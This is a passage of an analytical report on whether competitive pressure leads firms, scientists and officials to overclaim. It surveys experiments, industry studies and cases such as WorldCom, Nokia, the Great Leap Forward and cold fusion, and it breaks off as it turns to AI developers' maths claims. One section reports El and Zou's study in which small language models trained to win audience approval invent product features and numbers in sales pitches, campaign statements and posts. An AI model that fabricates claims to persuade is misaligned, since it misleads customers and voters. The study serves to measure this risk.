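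Both hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered failed. Participants chose the unsafe option 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, and their willingness to gamble in a separate task did not predict their choices. In a version added later, with a maximum risk of 10%, participants chose the unsafe option 64% of the time, a difference of about d = 0.3.

The main positive result comes from analyses that were not planned in advance. A player's odds of choosing unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after an opponent's unsafe choice as after a safe one. At that ratio, a player who chose unsafe half the time after an opponent's safe choice would do so about 70% of the time after an unsafe one. However, the difference may arise because some pairs take more risks than others throughout. The regression that Fernández Domingos and Han planned in advance allows for this.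 In that regression, among players who had just chosen safe themselves, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high after an opponent's unsafe choice as after a safe one (p = 0.057).

The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker. When both players had chosen safe in the previous round, each step by which a player trailed was associated with about 34% higher odds of an unsafe choice (p = 0.048). Without adjusting for the player's first-round choice, the increase is 27% and no longer statistically significant. After choosing unsafe themselves, players were instead estimated to be slightly more likely to choose unsafe again the further ahead they were. Fernández Domingos and Han describe these results as associations, not causal effects.

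Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have been more careful without one. It does suggest that people already in a race respond more to what a rival does than to the size of the danger.

### Language models that compete for approval

Overclaiming can also develop without any decision to deceive, if a speaker keeps repeating whatever persuades an audience. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested this with two small open language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed them to stay faithful to the source.

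Each model wrote two messages about the same item, and 20 simulated people commented on them and chose one. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played all 20, with a different character description for each. El and Zou then trained each model to write more like the message the majority preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. The trained models then competed against their untrained versions on 1,024 new items per task.

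A different model, GPT-4o, judged whether the messages were deceptive. It flagged a sales pitch that would probably count as an unfair or deceptive business practice. In one example, a trained model advertised a watch case as silicone although the product description did not mention silicone. The judge counted a campaign statement or post as disinformation if it contained any number missing from the source. This rule catches a post that gives a death toll of 80 when the article reported "at least 78", but it misses false statements without numbers.

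El and Zou summarise their results in three pairs of figures.

| Task | Competitive gain | Increase in deception | Share of messages flagged, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% | 5.70% → 6.97% |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% | 1.66% → 4.79% |

The increases in deception are relative to low starting levels. Disinformation on social media nearly tripled, but over 95% of posts still contained none by this measure. The competitive gains are percentage points above an even split, so 7.5% more engagement means the trained model won 57.5% of its contests against the untrained one.

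Two of the pairs combine results from different training runs. In sales, the 6.3% comes from Llama trained only on the audience's choices and the 14.0% from Llama trained with text feedback. In elections, the gain in votes comes from Llama and the rise in disinformation from Qwen. The pattern remains when both figures in a pair come from the same run. Llama trained with text feedback gained 5.9 points in sales with 14.0% more deception, and 4.9 points in elections with 26.2% more disinformation.

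The sales result is also fragile because an increase from 2.28% to 2.60% is only about three more pitches in 1,024. El and Zou ran the judge three times, and in two of the runs it flagged 2.54% of pitches both before and after training. The result for Qwen on social media is much firmer, because every run showed a large increase.

Success did not always bring more deception. Llama's social media posts became more popular while their rate of disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by traits such as age, education and income. The models again learned to win. Deceptive sales pitches and populist rhetoric again increased, but election disinformation did not change on average.

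Deception also explains little of the models' success. For Llama with text feedback, the judge flagged 2.6% of sales pitches. Even if all of these had won, instead of half, they would have added only 1.3 points to the win rate, which actually rose by 5.9. On social media, the same calculation for Qwen gives at most 2.4 of the 7.5 points. The models mostly won by writing more appealing messages, and some false claims came with the new style. Further training might have produced some of these errors whatever it rewarded. A comparison with models trained on randomly chosen messages would help settle this, but El and Zou do not report one.

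Thirty-eight human participants preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), close to the result with simulated shoppers. This supports using simulated audiences to predict which pitch people will like. The test does not show how real customers react to deception, because the participants never received the products and could not discover that a pitch was wrong.

### From the laboratory to an AI company

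The largest prize in these experiments was probably the €54 or so that a maze champion could earn, whereas an AI company may compete for billions. A larger prize makes lying more tempting, but a company also has more to lose if somebody exposes the lie. The students in Barcelona didn't risk exposure, since the experimenters paid them whatever they claimed and never learned who had cheated. They were more like a developer describing unpublished safety tests than one advertising the speed of a product that customers can time themselves.

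Reputation should make companies more honest than anonymous strangers, at least about things customers eventually discover. Huber and colleagues note that their participants competed against strangers, which may have affected how much they cared about the outcome. The AI race experiment had repeated rounds, but each pair met for only one race, and a player who took risks did not carry a bad reputation into the next. Repetition may also help caution spread. If players copy their rivals, as the race experiment suggests, one company's visible safe choice could make another company more likely to choose safely.

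A company's claims also pass through several people. A lawyer might remove a false sentence that a student working alone would have left in, while a marketing team might remove a researcher's caveats. None of these experiments measures which happens more often. They also didn't let participants admit a fault to investors or customers and see the response, so they provide almost no evidence on what companies lose by being candid.

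Simulated audiences are probably easier to fool than real ones. El and Zou point out that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise invented facts, which might reduce the deception that their training produced. But the same kind of selection can happen without a simulated audience or a language model. A company that tests several versions of an announcement and keeps the one that attracts the most customers is doing much the same thing, and its claims could come to exceed the evidence even if nobody there intends to mislead.

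## Statistical studies of other industries and of science

Unlike laboratory experimenters, researchers who study real industries can observe firms that must win customers to survive. They cannot assign rivals to firms at random, so the reliability of each study depends on how well its comparison separates the effect of competition from other influences.

### Customers who want a pass

New York State requires cars to pass an emissions test and licenses private garages to carry it out. The state fixes the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages cannot compete by charging less, but they can compete by passing cars that should fail. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, found that owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the following year. A garage that loses a customer can also lose years of repair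 work.

Bennett and colleagues analysed 28 million car tests that 11,423 stations carried out from 2007 to 2010, and counted each station's rivals within 0.2 miles. After adjusting for the car's make, model, age and mileage, the neighbourhood and the year, they found that each additional rival was associated with a pass rate 0.089 percentage points higher. About 7% of cars failed, so this is equivalent to roughly one failure in 80 becoming a pass. They estimate that stations would have failed at least 39,000 more cars over the four years, or about 0.14% of those tested, if none had had a rival that close. The first rival probably has about three times the effect of the average one.

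The details suggest cheating explains the difference. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes just before the test, but this also resets several indicators that recover only after substantial driving. Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 can pass with two indicators unset, and newer cars with only one, so erasing codes works better on older cars. Each additional rival raised the pass rate of older cars by about 0.25 points and had almost no effect on newer ones. Rivals also did not raise the pass rate of luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages. New stations, 40% of which closed within a year, responded about four times as strongly to rivals as established ones did.

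A further comparison, with some 442 stations that test only their own organisation's vehicles, is less convincing. These stations, run by bodies such as police departments and universities, have no customers to lose. Bennett and colleagues report that they did not become more lenient when other stations were nearby. However, the estimates imply that their pass rate fell by about 0.8 percentage points with each additional station nearby. If the lack of customers were the only difference, the rate should have stayed about the same, so stations in dense areas may differ in ways that the adjustments miss. Bennett and colleagues accept that their results do not definitively establish causation, because other local conditions may influence how many stations compete in an area.

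Credit ratings involve a similar conflict of interest. Companies pay agencies to rate their bonds and want high ratings, while investors want accurate ones. Two agencies, Moody's and S&P, dominated the industry until a third, Fitch, became a serious competitor. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) used Fitch's growth as a natural experiment. As competition from Fitch increased, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings. Their ratings also matched bond yields less closely and predicted defaults less well. This loss of accuracy is the most important finding, because higher ratings alone could just mean that the two agencies had previously been too strict.

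Fitch may, however, have gained customers mainly in industries whose ratings would have risen anyway. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, controlled for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. This fits the view that agencies avoid inflating ratings to protect their reputations.

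The results for government bonds are also mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers 2000 to 2016, finds that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ratings after another agency, DBRS, gained share. DBRS appears to have been relatively lenient, so the larger agencies did not simply copy its ratings. Pressure from regulators also weakened any tendency to inflate ratings to win business. The evidence that competition makes ratings less honest is weaker than the equivalent evidence for emissions tests.

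### Scientists who race to publish

Structural biologists determine the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) presents a model in which scientists decide how long to work on a project. More time improves the result but gives a rival a chance to publish first. Since the most promising projects attract the most rivals, the model predicts that scientists will rush the most important structures and produce their worst work on them.

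Hill and Stein tested whether competition lowers the quality of research, using the Protein Data Bank, a public archive founded in 1971 that provides objective quality measures for each structure. They compared structures by the scientific potential each had before anyone solved it. Structures with higher potential attracted more competition, took less time to complete and were of lower quality. Hill and Stein estimate that improving the low-quality structures would cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion.

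The main doubt is that important proteins might be harder to study, so Hill and Stein looked separately at scientists whose jobs give them less reason to care about publishing first. The link between potential and low quality was weaker among these scientists, which suggests that difficulty is not the whole explanation.

Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams whose rivals published first were only 2.6% less likely to publish their own work. These teams received less attention than the winners, but still got some. Scientists therefore appear to rush even when finishing second brings some reward. An AI developer that expects the leader to take most of the market would have a stronger reason to rush.

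These results are more about care than honesty, because the biologists published their structures in an archive where other scientists could see the quality measures. A biologist could therefore rush a structure without misleading anyone.

### What happened to people who exposed fraud

Candour has disadvantages for individuals as well as firms. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at American companies with more than $750 million in assets between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case to identify who first brought the fraud to light. The frauds remain allegations because most of the companies settled without admitting wrongdoing.

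The company's own management or board revealed the fraud in 64 cases. Of the other 152, employees exposed 17%, short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) 14%, financial analysts 14%, journalists 13% and industry regulators 13%. Auditors exposed about 11% and the SEC 7%. Clients and competitors together exposed only seven, or 5%. Competitors can in principle expose false claims, but in this sample they rarely did so openly. Some may have secretly tipped off a journalist or short seller.

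In 82% of the cases in which the employee's name is known (about 14 of 17), the employee reported being fired, leaving under pressure or losing significant responsibilities. Several said they could not find another job or had to move to another town. In another ten cases, the employees concealed their identity.

Auditors are paid by the companies they examine, and half of the 16 who exposed a fraud lost the client around that time. The figure was 15% for auditors whose client's fraud was exposed by someone else outside its management or board, and 5% for auditors at large companies generally. Auditors who exposed frauds did not win significantly more new clients to make up for the loss. Journalists, whose income depends on readers who want the story, did better. Within a year, 18% of those who exposed a fraud had a better job and none had a worse one, while 10% of comparable colleagues had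 moved up and 12% had moved down.

The figures for employees need some caution because Dyck and colleagues have no matching group of employees who stayed silent. Some whistleblowers sued for wrongful dismissal, and it is unclear whether they lost their jobs for raising concerns or went public because they had lost their jobs. On the other hand, people who expected the worst retaliation probably said nothing, which would make the average harm from speaking out greater than these cases suggest. Employees also came forward more often when they stood to gain money. They exposed 41% of frauds in healthcare, where the law can give them a share of money recovered for the government, and 14% in other industries.

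Dyck and colleagues do not compare industries with more and less competition, so their results show that people are penalised for exposing fraud, but not that competition makes the penalties worse. One of their cases involves a race. When a competitor announced that it would ship a 56K modem, Ascend Communications almost immediately announced that it would ship one sooner. Investors later alleged that Ascend had strong indications, including from its supplier, that this was impossible. A newspaper journalist exposed the problem.

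### Rivals who make concealment harder

Competition among news organisations can bring out facts that powerful people want to hide. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2008), in *Competition and Truth in the Market for News*, explain why with a simplified version of a model by the economists Besley and Prat. A government wants to suppress a story and is willing to pay up to V to do so. The story would earn R for an outlet that printed it alone, so the government must offer every outlet at least R. With N outlets, it can buy silence only if

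V ≥ N × R

For example, if V is 100 and R is 30, the government can silence three outlets for 90, but silencing a fourth would bring the cost to 120.

Competition can prompt a news organisation to publish what it has been withholding. In 2004, the American broadcaster CBS obtained photographs of soldiers abusing detainees in Iraq's Abu Ghraib prison, but delayed its report at the request of the most senior US military officer. It went ahead after learning that *The New Yorker* was about to publish some of the photographs.

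A rival also lets readers compare one outlet's coverage with another's. Readers may never learn of a story that their town's only newspaper omits, but if a second newspaper prints it, they can see that the first missed it. Gentzkow and Shapiro argue that this gives outlets a reason to investigate more thoroughly, even where they do not compete for the same readers.

These arguments assume that readers want the truth. Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, modelled readers who like to see their beliefs confirmed. In their model, on topics where readers share beliefs, competition lowers newspaper prices but does not make newspapers more accurate. Gentzkow, Shapiro and Sinkinson (2014), in *Competition and Ideological Diversity*, studied American newspapers from the early twentieth century and found that households preferred papers that shared their politics, and that newspapers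 used their political orientation to distinguish themselves from competitors.

Some readers choose a like-minded source because they think it is more accurate. Gentzkow and Shapiro expect competition to help these readers, because a rival can prove the source wrong and damage its reputation. Competition does much less for readers who knowingly prefer comfort to accuracy, and may even make their beliefs less accurate by giving them more ways to avoid unwelcome news. Gentzkow and Shapiro support these conclusions mainly with models and individual cases, which are weaker evidence about the size of any effect than the 28 million emissions tests.

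Restaurants offer a different test because customers' information changed, rather than the number of competitors. In 1998 Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grades that restaurants displayed in their windows. The economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that inspection scores then rose, customers responded more to differences in hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by about 20%. The hospital figures were important because the scores might have risen only because inspectors became more generous.

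A 2019 reanalysis by Daniel Ho and colleagues casts doubt on whether the grades reduced illness. A large salmonella outbreak had struck southern California shortly before the grades appeared, which made the later figures look better. Ho and colleagues found the same apparent improvement in nearby counties that had not changed their grading. Posted grades may still have led restaurants to compete on hygiene, but the evidence that the grades made customers safer is weak.

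### What the audience wants and what it can check

Competition gives firms a stronger reason to provide whatever wins customers, so it should make them less honest when customers want a flattering answer and more honest when customers want the truth and can check it.

A study of liver transplants shows why it matters whether claims can be checked. As Bennett and colleagues recount, the economist Jason Snyder found in 2010 that competition led transplant centres to exaggerate how ill their patients were. Centres admitted patients to intensive care unnecessarily, which moved those patients up the waiting list. The allocation system was meant to favour the sickest patients, but it relied on what the centres did and reported. Because rival centres exaggerated too, patients ended up about where they would have been if every centre had been honest, a pattern that closely resembles signal-jamming.

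| Case | What the audience wants | Can it check? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions tests | Drivers want a pass | Yes | More rivals, more lenient tests |
| Company credit ratings | Bond issuers want a high rating | Yes | Higher and less accurate ratings, though researchers dispute the rise |
| Liver transplants | The allocation system needs the truth | Poorly | Competing centres exaggerated |
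| News for readers who want accuracy | The truth | Partly, by comparing outlets | Rivals make concealment harder |
| News for readers who want agreement | Confirmation | They have little wish to | Slant persists |
| Protein structures | Other scientists want accurate results | Yes | More competition, faster and poorer work |

Protein structures do not fit the simple pattern. Competition made the work worse even though other scientists wanted accurate structures and could see measures of their quality, probably because most of the credit went to whoever published first. Quality checks kept the defects visible but did not remove the reward for speed. An audience that wants good work as well as honest reports must therefore avoid giving too much credit for being first.

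Six cases from different fields are a weak test, especially when one sorts them after learning the results. The emissions data provide a stronger test because similar businesses faced similar rivals, and leniency increased only where cheating was easy and customers were likely to leave. A clear counterexample would be a market in which customers wanted the truth and could check it before they paid, but sellers became less accurate as rivals entered. The number of firms may also matter less than how they compete. In the *Competition and Misconduct* model, markets with many small firms are not vulnerable to misconduct if firms respond to new rivals by specialising.

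### Which cases AI's audiences resemble

None of these studies measured AI companies, so the comparison with AI's audiences rests on similar incentives.

Customers who judge a model on everyday work are like Los Angeles diners, so companies that make false claims about ordinary capability should lose business to competitors. When the danger falls on other people, customers are more like New York drivers. A driver benefits from passing an emissions test while others breathe the fumes, and a customer may likewise prefer a model with fewer safeguards if others bear the risk.

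Like Ascend's shareholders, investors deciding whether to buy shares depend on forecasts. Once they own shares, their interests become more like those of a company issuing bonds, because a flattering account can raise the price the next investor pays.

Job candidates who already believe in a company's mission may accept its claims too easily, like newspaper readers who prefer papers that agree with them. Those who discover a problem after joining may face the same risks as the employees who exposed corporate fraud.

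Governments that want accurate safety tests but rely on evaluators whom developers choose and pay are in the same position as New York State. An evaluator that fails a model might lose the developer's business to a more lenient one, just as a strict garage loses drivers. But officials who want to hear that their own country leads in AI are more like readers who want their beliefs confirmed, and competition among developers may give them more of what they want to hear.

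## Case histories from outside AI

Case histories can show who knew that a report was false or why they kept quiet, which statistical studies rarely do. The four here concern two companies, a government and a university. In three, the false claims lasted for years, and in the fourth, rival scientists discredited them within six weeks.

### WorldCom

In the late 1990s, American telecommunications companies competed to build internet networks. Much of the industry believed that internet traffic doubled about every 100 days. A US Department of Commerce white paper repeated the figure in April 1998 and attributed it to UUNet, a WorldCom subsidiary that was one of the largest carriers of internet traffic.

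At that rate, traffic would grow about 2,000-fold in three years. Odlyzko (2000), in *Internet growth*, found that it was growing by about 100% a year, or eightfold in three years. The claim had once been roughly true, because traffic doubled every three or four months in 1995 and 1996.

Outsiders had little data to check the claim against. CAIDA, a research group that measures the internet, noted in 2001 that there had been no real data since 1995, when the publicly funded network NSFNET closed. The best later figures were probably those the US Department of Justice collected when WorldCom tried to merge with its rival Sprint, but the department did not publish them. Odlyzko, who worked for AT&T, another WorldCom competitor, contradicted the claim in 1998 and again in 2000, though he had to rely on incomplete statistics. According to Techdirt's *The Internet Was Never Growing So Fast*, no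 one listened. One reason, the telecoms analyst Scott Cleland said in an interview for Frontline's *The Wall Street Fix* (2003), was that the companies, their banks and their investors had no incentive to burst the bubble.

It is less clear that WorldCom's executives lied about traffic. Cleland believes the telecoms companies knew the growth figure was wildly inflated. But Odlyzko (2010), in *off-topic*, a discussion on a network engineers' mailing list, explained that from 1997 to 2001 two senior UUNet executives mostly described the capacity of UUNet's own network, not traffic. Yu (2010), in the same discussion, recalled that the claim did concern traffic, but only UUNet's, and came from figures for a limited period. She thought it unfair to assume anyone had deliberately misled the public. On either account, the original claim was about one company, and people repeated it as a fact about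 the whole internet.

WorldCom's accounts, by contrast, were certainly false. The company recorded ordinary running costs as investments, which made it look far more profitable than it was. *The Economic Consequences of Accounting Fraud in Product Markets* (Sadka, 2006) explains why this hurt competitors as well as investors. A firm that pretends to be efficient must cut its prices or expand its market share, as an efficient firm would, or the market will notice the fraud.

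A carrier whose calls cost it 10 cents a minute might report a cost of 8 cents. To keep up the pretence, it charges 9 cents and loses a cent on every minute. An honest rival with a cost of 9.5 cents is more efficient, but even if it doesn't believe it is in a race, it must now either lose customers or sell at a loss. Its investors will also ask why its costs are so high.

Similarly, WorldCom's competitors AT&T and Sprint made business decisions in the belief that its success was real, according to *The Cost of Securities*, a law article on the harm that fraud does beyond a company's own shareholders. Sidak (2003), in *The Failure of Good Intentions*, argues that WorldCom's false accounts and traffic reports encouraged companies to overinvest and harmed rivals, workers and the government. AT&T had employed the man who debunked the traffic claim, but a traffic estimate could not show its managers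 that WorldCom's profits were invented.

Some people inside WorldCom knew about the fraud. In their *Report of Investigation*, investigators for the company's board blamed the chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, for the culture and much of the pressure behind it. They said it lasted as long as it did because finance and accounting staff lacked the courage to expose it, and because the outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, did inadequate work. Dyck and colleagues found that auditors who expose a client often lose its business. WorldCom's own internal auditors, led by Cynthia Cooper, eventually uncovered the false entries, and the company announced on 25 June 2002 that it would restate its results.

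The fraud bankrupted WorldCom and destroyed tens of billions of dollars of shareholders' money. *The Cost of Securities* reports that the company had shed 33,000 employees, over a third of its workforce, by the time it emerged from bankruptcy two years later, and that its general unsecured creditors received 36 cents on the dollar.

Losses across the industry were much larger, and WorldCom caused an unknown share of them. Criterion Economics' *Why Did the U.S. Telecommunications Industry Collapse?* estimates that wireless carriers and equipment makers lost $750 billion in market value between January 2001 and June 2002. It also warns against blaming the collapse on corruption alone.

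### Nokia

Nokia sold about half of the world's smartphones in 2007, the year Apple launched the iPhone. Three years later its share had fallen to 34%, and it eventually left the phone business. *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process* (Vuori and Huy, 2016) studies what went wrong through 76 interviews with Nokia's managers and engineers and with outside experts.

The company's staff knew the iPhone's specifications about a year before the launch, and the chief executive raised the lack of touch screens at every meeting of the executive group. Top managers feared Apple and Google, and feared that investors might punish them for a single bad quarter. They responded by demanding faster work from middle managers.

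Those middle managers were also afraid, but mainly of their superiors and of colleagues in other units. Several described the chairman, who had been chief executive until 2006, shouting at people in front of others. One software manager recalled that anyone who told the chairman things were going badly would soon be doing badly himself. Another said that managers who did not accept unreasonable deadlines were labelled losers. Top managers also favoured newcomers who promised more.

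Some Nokia staff built demonstrations that faked progress, hid bad results from usability tests, or waited for someone else to mention a problem first. The executives, none of whom was a software engineer, came to believe the software was much better than it was. One thought a touch-screen phone was almost ready when it was badly delayed. Nokia did not launch its first high-end, touch-only phone until October 2010, more than three years after the iPhone.

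Fear of competitors led to overclaiming in public as well. Top managers knew that Symbian, the operating system on most of Nokia's smartphones, was inferior to Apple's and would take years to replace. One told Vuori and Huy that he could not admit this publicly for fear of losing Symbian sales. In November 2008 the chief executive said Nokia was definitely ahead of Google's Android. Such statements also reassured Nokia's staff. Many middle managers believed the iPhone was a bad phone, partly because their leaders played down the threat and partly because Nokia's older models were still selling in huge numbers.

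This case complicates the idea that competition makes people hide bad news. The managers who hid it worried too much about their bosses and not enough about Apple. Competition affected them only indirectly, through pressure from executives who were frightened of it. In a company where executives rewarded early warnings, the same competition might have made staff more forthcoming.

Nokia's later history lends this some support. Vuori and Huy went on to study how the company changed between 2007 and 2013. *Nokia had to weed out a culture of fear* (2018), an account of that research, describes how the board set new rules for discussion, asked for many strategic options instead of one, and steered top managers towards data that contradicted their instincts. Trust between the board and top managers grew, even though Nokia's rivals were by then stronger than ever.

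The interviews took place between 2012 and 2014, when everyone knew that Nokia had failed, and people who had missed deadlines may have preferred to remember that fear silenced them. Vuori and Huy tried to guard against this by asking people at different levels about the same events and checking their accounts against documents from the time, including a 2007 consultant's report that described a lack of courage at Nokia. They also sent their findings to 331 former managers and invited disagreement. Only 37 replied in writing, and 34 of them confirmed the main points, but managers who disliked the study may have ignored it.

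### The Great Leap Forward

In the third case, the competitors were officials of one government. In 1958 Mao Zedong, China's leader, launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to raise farm and industrial output rapidly. Local officials raced to announce record harvests, which they called "satellites", and the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, celebrated them in hundreds of articles. *The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025) cites estimates that the national figures overstated grain output by 88% in 1958 and 59% in 1959.

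The exaggeration was deadly because the state based its demands on the reported harvest. Local officials had to procure 80% to 90% of the surplus, the grain left after local needs were met. For example, a village that harvests 100 tonnes and needs 70 has a surplus of 30. At a rate of 80%, the state takes 24 tonnes and leaves 76. If officials report 130 tonnes, the surplus appears to be 60, so the state takes 48 and leaves 52, about a quarter less than the village needs.

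Officials who had announced record harvests could not easily retract them. When they failed to find the grain, they accused farmers of hiding it and had their homes searched. Between 1957 and 1959 the harvest fell by 13% but the state took 40% more grain, so its share of the harvest rose by about 60%.

Farmers and local officials knew how much the fields had really produced, but they had recently seen what happened to people who criticised the party. In 1957 Mao encouraged criticism and then punished those who offered it. The party branded nearly half a million people "rightists", and many lost their jobs and were sent to labour camps or collective farms.

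High rank did not protect critics either. In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, sent Mao a private letter that criticised the campaign's excesses. Mao circulated the letter, removed Peng from office and began a new drive against "right opportunists". In the counties that He and Wu studied, the average death rate rose from 18 per thousand people in 1959 to 28 in 1960, the worst year of the famine. In normal years it was 10 to 13. The famine killed about 30 million people in all. No one can say how many would have lived if Mao had accepted Peng's criticism.

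Two groups of researchers have tried to measure what drove the officials. Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, tested the role of ambition. Lower-ranking alternate members of the party's Central Committee could hope for promotion to full membership, which brought much greater privileges. Full members had less to compete for, because the next step was the Politburo. Farley (2011), in *Displays of Loyalty*, cites Kung and Chen's explanation that this body of about 20 people was almost closed to anyone who had not taken part in the party's early struggles. If ambition mattered, provinces run by alternates should have handed over more grain. Kung and Chen reported that excess procurement was about 3% higher in those provinces, which corresponded to roughly 1.1 additional deaths per thousand people.

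That result is no longer safe to rely on. In 2023, the editors of the *American Political Science Review*, which had published the study, warned in a notice also titled *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* that the study may contain errors that make its core findings unreliable. Kung and Chen say the original data are unavailable. In *The Emperor Strikes Back* (2014), Kung compared members ranked just above and just below the line between the two groups, and found a difference three times as large as the overall one. But this is a follow-up by one of the same researchers, not independent confirmation. It is still unclear whether competition for promotion increased the excess.

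He and Wu tested whether fear led officials to take too much grain. They counted the victims of the 1957 purge in about 1,400 counties and compared counties with many victims to counties with few. An increase from 55 victims to 226 was associated with an 11-point rise in the probability that officials would leave farmers with less than 165 kilograms of grain per person, roughly the subsistence level. It was also associated with a rise in the death rate from 26 to 28 per thousand in a famine year. Earlier campaigns of repression that had nothing to do with grain policy showed no such link, which makes it less likely that these counties were more brutal in general.

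The evidence that purges led to false reports is weaker. He and Wu collected 1,888 record yields from the *People's Daily*. Their estimates imply that the same increase in victims raised a county's chance of announcing a record in a given year by only about 2 percentage points, and this result is barely statistically significant. Their study is also better evidence of the penalty for candour than of rivalry. An official who feared a purge had reason to exaggerate even if no neighbour was competing with him, although each neighbour's record made an honest figure look more suspicious.

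### Cold fusion

Nuclear fusion, the process that powers the sun, normally requires temperatures of millions of degrees. On 23 March 1989, two chemists, Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann, told a press conference at the University of Utah that they had achieved fusion at room temperature with laboratory equipment. The university announced that the world might someday rely on fusion for clean, virtually inexhaustible energy.

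Pons and Fleischmann had a rival about 40 miles away. Steven Jones, a physicist at Brigham Young University, was working on a related form of fusion and had reviewed their funding proposal for the US Department of Energy. The two groups agreed to submit their papers on the same day. According to Axios' *The University of Utah claimed it achieved cold fusion 35 years ago* (2024), Pons and Fleischmann broke the agreement and sent theirs early. University of Utah administrators then held the press conference before the paper appeared, to protect patent claims the university had made that month. Deseret News' *25 years ago a dream caught fire and died* reports that critics thought the university rushed because it feared Jones would publish first.

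Delay looked risky to the university. If the discovery was real, the university could have lost the credit and the patents by spending a few more months on checks. If it was false, the university stood to lose mainly its reputation. The structural biologists Hill and Stein studied faced the same choice, with less money at stake.

Other laboratories had strong reasons to repeat the experiment, since they could either share in a historic discovery or correct a mistaken claim. A group of nearly 40 people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began each day by reviewing the latest rumours. *Quest for Fusion* (Engineering & Science, 1989) recounts that a few junior researchers at the California Institute of Technology started "as a lark", and that the work grew until it took over a nuclear astrophysics facility for months.

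At first the rush also produced more errors. Groups at Stanford, Texas A&M and several foreign institutions reported some success, usually sporadic bursts of particles. But hundreds of others, including teams at Los Alamos, Yale and Lawrence Livermore, found nothing.

Physicists also examined the original data. Fusion of this kind should release neutrons, which produce gamma rays with a recognisable pattern of energies. The American Physical Society's *Press Release for Special Sessions on Cold Fusion* (1989) lists three faults found in the Utah measurements. The gamma-ray peak was narrower than the apparatus could have produced. The data lacked a bump that scattered gamma rays should have caused. Pons and Fleischmann had also calculated a rate of neutron production 40 times too high.

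By early May most physicists at the society's meeting had rejected the claim. Jones, who had reported neutrons at a rate many orders of magnitude lower, fared better. The Los Angeles Times' *Cold Fusion Dispute Boils; Panelists Ridicule Claims* notes that the panel that dismissed the Utah result was not yet ready to judge his. His more limited claim had won him much less attention in March, but he did not face the same ridicule when physicists turned against the Utah result.

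The verdict did not immediately end funding. Pons and Fleischmann were due to meet White House officials that week, and in August the university spent $4.5 million on a National Cold Fusion Institute. Its researchers eventually concluded that the effect was much weaker than first claimed, if it existed at all.

### Who could check, how fast, and who paid

| Case | Could outsiders check? | How long did it take? | Who paid? |
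|---|---|---|---|
| WorldCom's traffic claim | Only roughly, from partial data | Odlyzko objected in 1998, but many still believed it in 2000 | Investors and companies that built too much |
| WorldCom's accounts | No | Until insiders exposed them in June 2002 | Shareholders, creditors, staff and honest rivals |
| Nokia's software | Only after the phones went on sale | About three years | Nokia's shareholders and staff |
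| Grain reports | No, and critics risked punishment | Several years | Farmers |
| Cold fusion | Yes, with their own equipment | Under six weeks | The university, and laboratories that spent months on it |

Unlike the claims in the other cases, the cold fusion claim was specific enough for a laboratory to test without the claimants' help, and scientists could build a reputation by refuting it. Odlyzko had the expertise to challenge the traffic claim but lacked the data, and his audience was making money from the error. Nokia's engineers and China's farmers had the best information, but the people they depended on did not want to hear it.

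The cases also differ in how much of the damage fell on those who made the false claims. Pons, Fleischmann and their university bore much of the embarrassment. China's officials kept their posts by exaggerating, and farmers starved as a result. Nokia's executives fall somewhere in between, because staff under pressure from them gave them false information, and they lost their market.

Of the claims AI developers make, benchmark scores for released models most resemble the claims about cold fusion, and internal safety test results most resemble the claims about Nokia's unfinished software.

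### What cases chosen for their failures cannot show

WorldCom, Nokia and the Great Leap Forward are famous because they ended badly, so they can't show how often competition leads to false claims. Even if every disaster involved intense rivalry, rivalry might be just as intense where nothing goes wrong.

These cases also cannot separate the effect of competition from that of other causes, such as Ebbers at WorldCom, a chairman whom people feared at Nokia, and a leader who sent critics to labour camps in China. Samsung faced the same competition from Apple as Nokia did, but it adopted Google's Android and prospered. Similar interviews at Samsung would be needed to learn whether its managers were more candid or merely chose better software.

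The cold fusion case has the opposite bias, since it appears here because rivals corrected the error. Scientific claims that no one tried to replicate leave no such record, and neither do errors that all the competitors shared. A fairer test would pick companies or laboratories before anyone knew how they would turn out, record what they claimed and how many rivals they had, and check years later which claims were true.

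## AI developers' public claims, checked against later evidence

Mathematics is a convenient place to start checking AI developers' claims because outsiders can test a published proof without the claimant's help, as they could test cold fusion. OpenAI and Anthropic now use solutions to old problems to market their best models, according to the Hindustan Times article *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. The most disputed of these claims came in September 2026, when OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had settled a question about fluids that had been open for about 90 years.

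### A race that began with a rumour

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f,  ∇ · u = 0

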